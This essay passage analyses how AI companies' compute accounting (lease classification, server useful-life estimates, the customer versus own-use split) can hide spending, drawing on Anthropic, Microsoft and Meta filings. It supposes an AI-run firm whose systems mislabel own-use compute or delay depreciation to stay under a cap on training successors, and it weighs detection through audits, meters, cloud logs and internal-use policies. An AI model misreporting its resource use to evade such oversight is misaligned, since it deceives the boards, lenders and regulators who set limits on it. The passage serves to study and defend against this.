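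Anthropic avoids the problem by not splitting its main compute figure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports the total for the first half of the year from the company's stock market prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Revenue in the same period was $16.286 billion. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, calculates that this expense fell from $2.51 per dollar of revenue at the start of 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic reports the inverse, revenue per dollar of compute expense, and calls it "compute efficiency". It was 2.08 in that quarter and fell to 1.72 in the third, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. Anthropic attributed the accompanying fall in its margin mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term compute.

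Sacra points out that the ratio includes spending beyond serving customers, so it can improve because Anthropic serves customers more cheaply or because it trains less. In the second quarter the expense was $5.6 billion. If 60% of that was for Anthropic's own use, as in Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, the company spent $3.4 billion on itself and earned a margin of about 81% on serving customers. If the share was 30%, it spent $1.7 billion on itself and the margin was about 66%.

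One advantage of reporting compute as a single line is that nobody can make the total look better by moving compute from one purpose to another. A published split would be much more informative, but an AI-run firm could skew it that way.

### Leases, and Microsoft's longer-lived buildings

Many people judge how much a company is investing in AI by its capital expenditure, but that figure can depend on an accounting estimate. In its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) lowered its capital expenditure forecast for calendar 2026 from $190 billion (CFO Dive, 2026) to about $175 billion after extending the assumed life of its data centres and office buildings from 15 years to 25. Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, said its investment plans were otherwise unchanged.

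A building's life can affect capital expenditure through leases. When a lease covers most of an asset's remaining economic life, US rules treat it as a finance lease, which is close to buying the asset with borrowed money. Companies commonly take "most" to mean 75%. A lease can also qualify in other ways, such as when the payments are worth nearly as much as the building. Any other lease is an operating lease, which is more like ordinary rent. Microsoft includes finance leases in its capital expenditure but not operating leases.

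Suppose a company rents a data centre for 15 years at $100 million a year. If the building's life is 15 years, the lease covers all of it, so it is a finance lease. At an interest rate of 5%, the payments have a present value of about $1.04 billion, which the company adds to capital expenditure when the lease begins. If the building's life is 25 years, the lease covers 60% of it. Provided that none of the other tests for a finance lease is met, it is an operating lease and adds nothing to capital expenditure, although the company still pays the landlord $100 million a year.

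Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), a blog's quarterly count of the hyperscalers' spending, concludes that overall spending is unchanged and that Microsoft has moved $15 billion from capital expenditure to operating expenses. Overall spending is unchanged, but the $15 billion would reach operating expenses only over many years. A finance lease enters capital expenditure at its full value on the first day, while an operating lease is expensed year by year. In the example, $1.04 billion leaves this year's capital expenditure and at most $100 million is added to this year's expenses. The change took effect only in July, so the $15 billion reflects half a year of new leases.

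Microsoft announced the change and gave its effect, so this wasn't concealment. Dan Romanoff, a Morningstar analyst, told clients that he didn't find it controversial. Operating leases also stay on the balance sheet as assets and liabilities. The change even makes free cash flow slightly more accurate. Microsoft's free cash flow is its cash from operations minus the cash it pays for property and equipment, which was $55.4 billion minus $35.8 billion in the latest quarter. Neither number included another $5.6 billion of finance leases, which Microsoft counted as capital expenditure. But operating lease payments reduce cash from operations, so they will lower free cash flow as Microsoft pays them.

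The episode does support the premise that headline figures rest on estimates. A judgment about data-centre buildings lowered capital expenditure, the industry's most closely watched number, by 8%, while Microsoft expected only a "minimal benefit" to operating income. Anyone who used capital expenditure to track how fast a company was adding computing power would have seen a cut that didn't happen.

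The same rule applies to chips. Parekh lists about $161 billion of five-year leases through which Anthropic will get Google's TPU chips from Broadcom, a chip company. Five years is 83% of a six-year life but 71% of a seven-year life, so assuming one more year of life could take such a lease below the usual 75% threshold for a finance lease. It would probably still count as a finance lease, because five years of payments on a fast-ageing chip are likely to be worth nearly the chip's whole price.

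### Machines that are waiting, and machines that belong to someone else

A company also decides when its new servers are ready for use, which is when depreciation starts. Microsoft said in July that it had cut the time from delivery to operation for new GPUs in its largest regions by almost half over the year, so the wait is long enough to be worth shortening. For $6 billion of servers with a three-year life, each month of waiting postpones $167 million of depreciation. An AI-run firm could label a long training run for its next model as a test and claim that the cluster was not yet ready for use. Total depreciation would be the same, but a three-month delay could cut the first year's charge by a quarter.

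Rented capacity shows up even less in the figures that investors usually check. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's capital expenditure in the first half of 2026 was $482 million. That was about 5% of its compute expense for the same period, so an investor who looked only at capital expenditure would have missed nearly all of its computing. However, rent is expensed as the months pass, so a company can't spread it over a longer period by changing a useful-life estimate.

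That protection is about to weaken. Tully describes a new "hybrid" approach in which Anthropic will buy some of its own chips and equip data centres that other companies operate. Forlini (2026) reports the same plan in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Anthropic will then have to choose a useful life for its chips, as the hyperscalers do, and that choice will affect its compute expense.

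Future rent is hard to add up, and careful readers of the same document reach different totals. Forlini puts it at up to $567 billion. Tully counts $630 billion in seven contracts, 70% of it non-cancellable, while Parekh and Mowshowitz both arrive at roughly $800 billion. One difficulty is deciding what counts as a commitment. SpaceX, the rocket company, also runs AI data centres, and its prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), describes one of its contracts with Anthropic. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. Anthropic would pay roughly $44 billion if the contract ran its full term, but under $4 billion if either side gave notice immediately.

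Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* note lists non-cancellable commitments of $42 billion for the rest of 2026 and $48 billion for 2027, but it combines rented cloud capacity with servers, data centres and consumer gadgets. Meta signed another $24 billion of contracts in April 2026. It may also have to buy up to $14.7 billion of cloud capacity over five years, though that amount will fall if the cloud company finds other customers for it. According to Platformonomics, Meta is putting more data centres into off-balance-sheet deals, most recently with the investment firm BlackRock, so its actual spending is higher than its capital expenditure. None of these figures separates what Meta will use to train models from what it will use to run Instagram.

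### An example with $12 billion of servers

Suppose an AI-run firm pays $12 billion for servers that will be worth using for three years, and uses half of them for itself. Accurate accounts would show own-use depreciation of $2 billion a year ($6 billion divided by three). If the firm's systems instead choose a six-year life and label only 30% of the use as the firm's own, reported own-use depreciation falls to $0.6 billion a year ($3.6 billion divided by six).

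| Share labelled own-use | Useful life | Own-use charge per year | Own-use charge over the whole life | Cash paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 years | $2.0bn | $6.0bn | $12bn |
| 50% | 6 years | $1.0bn | $6.0bn | $12bn |
| 30% | 3 years | $1.2bn | $3.6bn | $12bn |
| 30% | 6 years | $0.6bn | $3.6bn | $12bn |

The longer life halves the yearly charge, and the wrong label takes off another 40%. The longer life has the larger effect in any one year, but it only delays the expense, since the firm still records the full $6 billion over the life of the servers. The wrong label permanently moves $2.4 billion into the cost of serving customers. The longer life also leaves the own-use share of depreciation at 50%, so it would not mislead anyone who tracked that share instead of the dollar amount.

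Neither estimate would look absurd. Most hyperscalers assume a useful life of six years. A 30% share for research would be half of what Epoch AI estimated for Anthropic in 2025, but a company with many customers could plausibly have a share that low.

### Objections

Assuming a longer useful life only delays an expense, but for a firm that keeps buying more servers, as the hyperscalers do, the delay can last for years. A shareholder who learns in 2029 that profits in 2026 were too high has lost some money. For someone watching own-use compute to notice when an AI-run firm puts unusual resources into a successor system, a charge that arrives three years late is of little use. Training a model takes months, so the successor would be in service long before its full cost appeared in the accounts.

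The delayed charge may also appear outside research expense. If the firm scraps the servers after three years on a six-year schedule, research expense might include only $3 billion of the $6 billion in server costs for the systems' own use. The firm would record the other $3 billion as a loss on retired equipment, which readers tend to treat as a one-off.

Cash is a much better defence against a wrong useful life. The firm paid $12 billion in every row of the table, and the cash flow statement would show that whatever life its accountants assumed. But the statement would give only the total, without separating servers that answer customers from servers that train models, so it can't reveal mislabelled compute. For an AI-run firm, the split of compute between these uses therefore deserves more attention than the useful life that critics have argued about since 2025.

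Auditors should catch some of this. To check a split of compute, they would have to examine records of which jobs ran on which machines, and the firm's own systems would probably produce those records. A wrong split also doesn't change net income, so an auditor with limited time has less reason to investigate it.

One objection is that companies today have an incentive to overstate their own-use compute rather than hide it. Investors like a high gross margin, and a company can raise its margin by classifying a computing job as research instead of a cost of revenue. The US tax credit for research spending, which can include rented computing, adds to the incentive. An AI-run firm that hid own-use compute would report lower gross margins and either give up some of the credit or file a tax return that disagreed with its accounts. Such a disagreement would be the kind of evidence used against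 Waste Management's officers, who used two different useful lives for the same truck.

The hypothesis that the firm would understate its own-use compute needs a motive strong enough to outweigh the incentive to overstate it. A spending cap would provide one. If the board, a lender or a regulator limited how much the firm could spend on training successors to the AI system that runs it, the reported own-use figure would determine whether the firm was within the limit, and a system instructed to expand its capabilities would benefit from a low figure. Even without any wish to deceive, a system with two defensible ways to divide compute between its own use and other uses might keep choosing the one that let its work continue. Without a cap or a reporting threshold, the argument is much weaker.

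US law currently requires a public company's chief executive and finance chief to certify the accounts personally, and that would presumably still apply to an AI-run firm with public shareholders. But if AI systems made the depreciation estimates, the certification would be only as reliable as the officers' ability to check them. At Waste Management, investigators could rely on people who had disagreed or kept files, such as the controller whose study contradicted the salvage values. An AI-run firm would have fewer such people, but it might have far better records if it stored everything its systems wrote to each other where the systems couldn't edit it. Whether its estimates would be harder or easier to investigate than an ordinary company's depends mostly on whether it kept such records.

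### Records that the firm doesn't write

The best checks use records that suppliers, utilities and customers keep for their own purposes, because those records don't depend on the firm's estimates.

SpaceX published the monthly fee in Anthropic's contract in May 2026, five months before Anthropic made its own prospectus public. If Anthropic paid the full fee throughout the third quarter, SpaceX received $3.75 billion, or 38% of the $9.863 billion that Anthropic reported for compute and infrastructure that quarter. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which a journalist obtained and the Financial Times verified. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs that year went to Microsoft.

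Sellers' accounts are often not detailed enough to confirm such a number. Microsoft said that its cloud revenue passed $214 billion in the year to June 2026, and that nearly 90% of it came from customers other than frontier model companies. That leaves a little over $21 billion from those companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. This total is compatible with OpenAI's accounts, but the periods differ, and readers can't work out a single customer's bill from it.

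A rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs costs about $4.5 million, including its share of the building. Equipment makes up 80% of a data centre's cost (Tully's figure), so $12 billion of equipment would be roughly 3,300 racks, or 240,000 GPUs. The manufacturer knows how many GPUs it shipped. The fleet table that Rajgopal wants from Meta would give the buyer's count, and the two should match. Comparing them would expose a firm that understated its fleet, but it wouldn't show what the firm used the chips for.

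**Electricity.** Those racks would draw about 500 megawatts at full load, half the capacity that Microsoft added in the quarter to June 2026. The utility's meter reading would be the same whether the company assumed a three-year or a six-year life. Metering is especially good for catching a company that keeps a cluster in "testing", since 120,000 GPUs that the accounts describe as not yet in use shouldn't be drawing 250 megawatts for months. It is poor evidence of how the company splits its compute between customers and its own training. Customers use AI more in the daytime while training runs around the clock, but a company can fill quiet hours with customers' less urgent jobs, which makes the two patterns look alike.

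When the firm rents its computing, the cloud provider logs how many chips each job used and for how long. A job that runs on thousands of linked GPUs for six weeks is almost certainly training, and the provider can see that without reading the customer's data. Short bursts across many separate servers could be customer service, internal agents or experiments, and the logs are much less help in telling these apart. If the firm owns its data centres, it keeps the logs itself, and no provider holds a separate record.

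An outsider could use customers' bills to check the firm's figures by adding up how much AI output it sold, estimating the computing needed to produce it, and treating the remainder as own use or idle time. If the sales in the example needed half of the machines, a claim that customers used 70% of them would look wrong. But the estimate is unreliable because the computing needed per unit of output changes very fast. Microsoft reported that it had quadrupled the throughput of its Copilot assistant's workloads since the start of 2026. If the firm were twice as efficient as the outsider assumed, its customers would have needed only a quarter of the machines, and own use could be as high as 75%. That 25-point error would be larger than the gap between 30% and 50% that the outsider was trying to detect.

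None of these records shows a job's purpose as directly as a log that someone writes when the job starts. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes something close to that, for safety rather than accounting reasons. The paper is about models that companies use internally before, or without, releasing them. Its main concerns are that a misaligned system could influence the research that produces its successors, and that a few people could gain great power without anyone outside noticing. Its recommendations include written policies on who may use an internal model and for what, oversight inside the company, and sharing some information with selected outsiders.

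Such a policy would force the firm to state the purpose of internal jobs before anyone knows which classifications would help the quarter's results. Those statements would be harder to manipulate than an allocation the finance system works out afterwards, but someone outside the firm would still need to check them. Mowshowitz understands Anthropic's filing as accepting embedded evaluators, who test models from inside the company. They could compare the stated purpose of large jobs with the research share in the accounts, if their access terms covered compute records as well as models.
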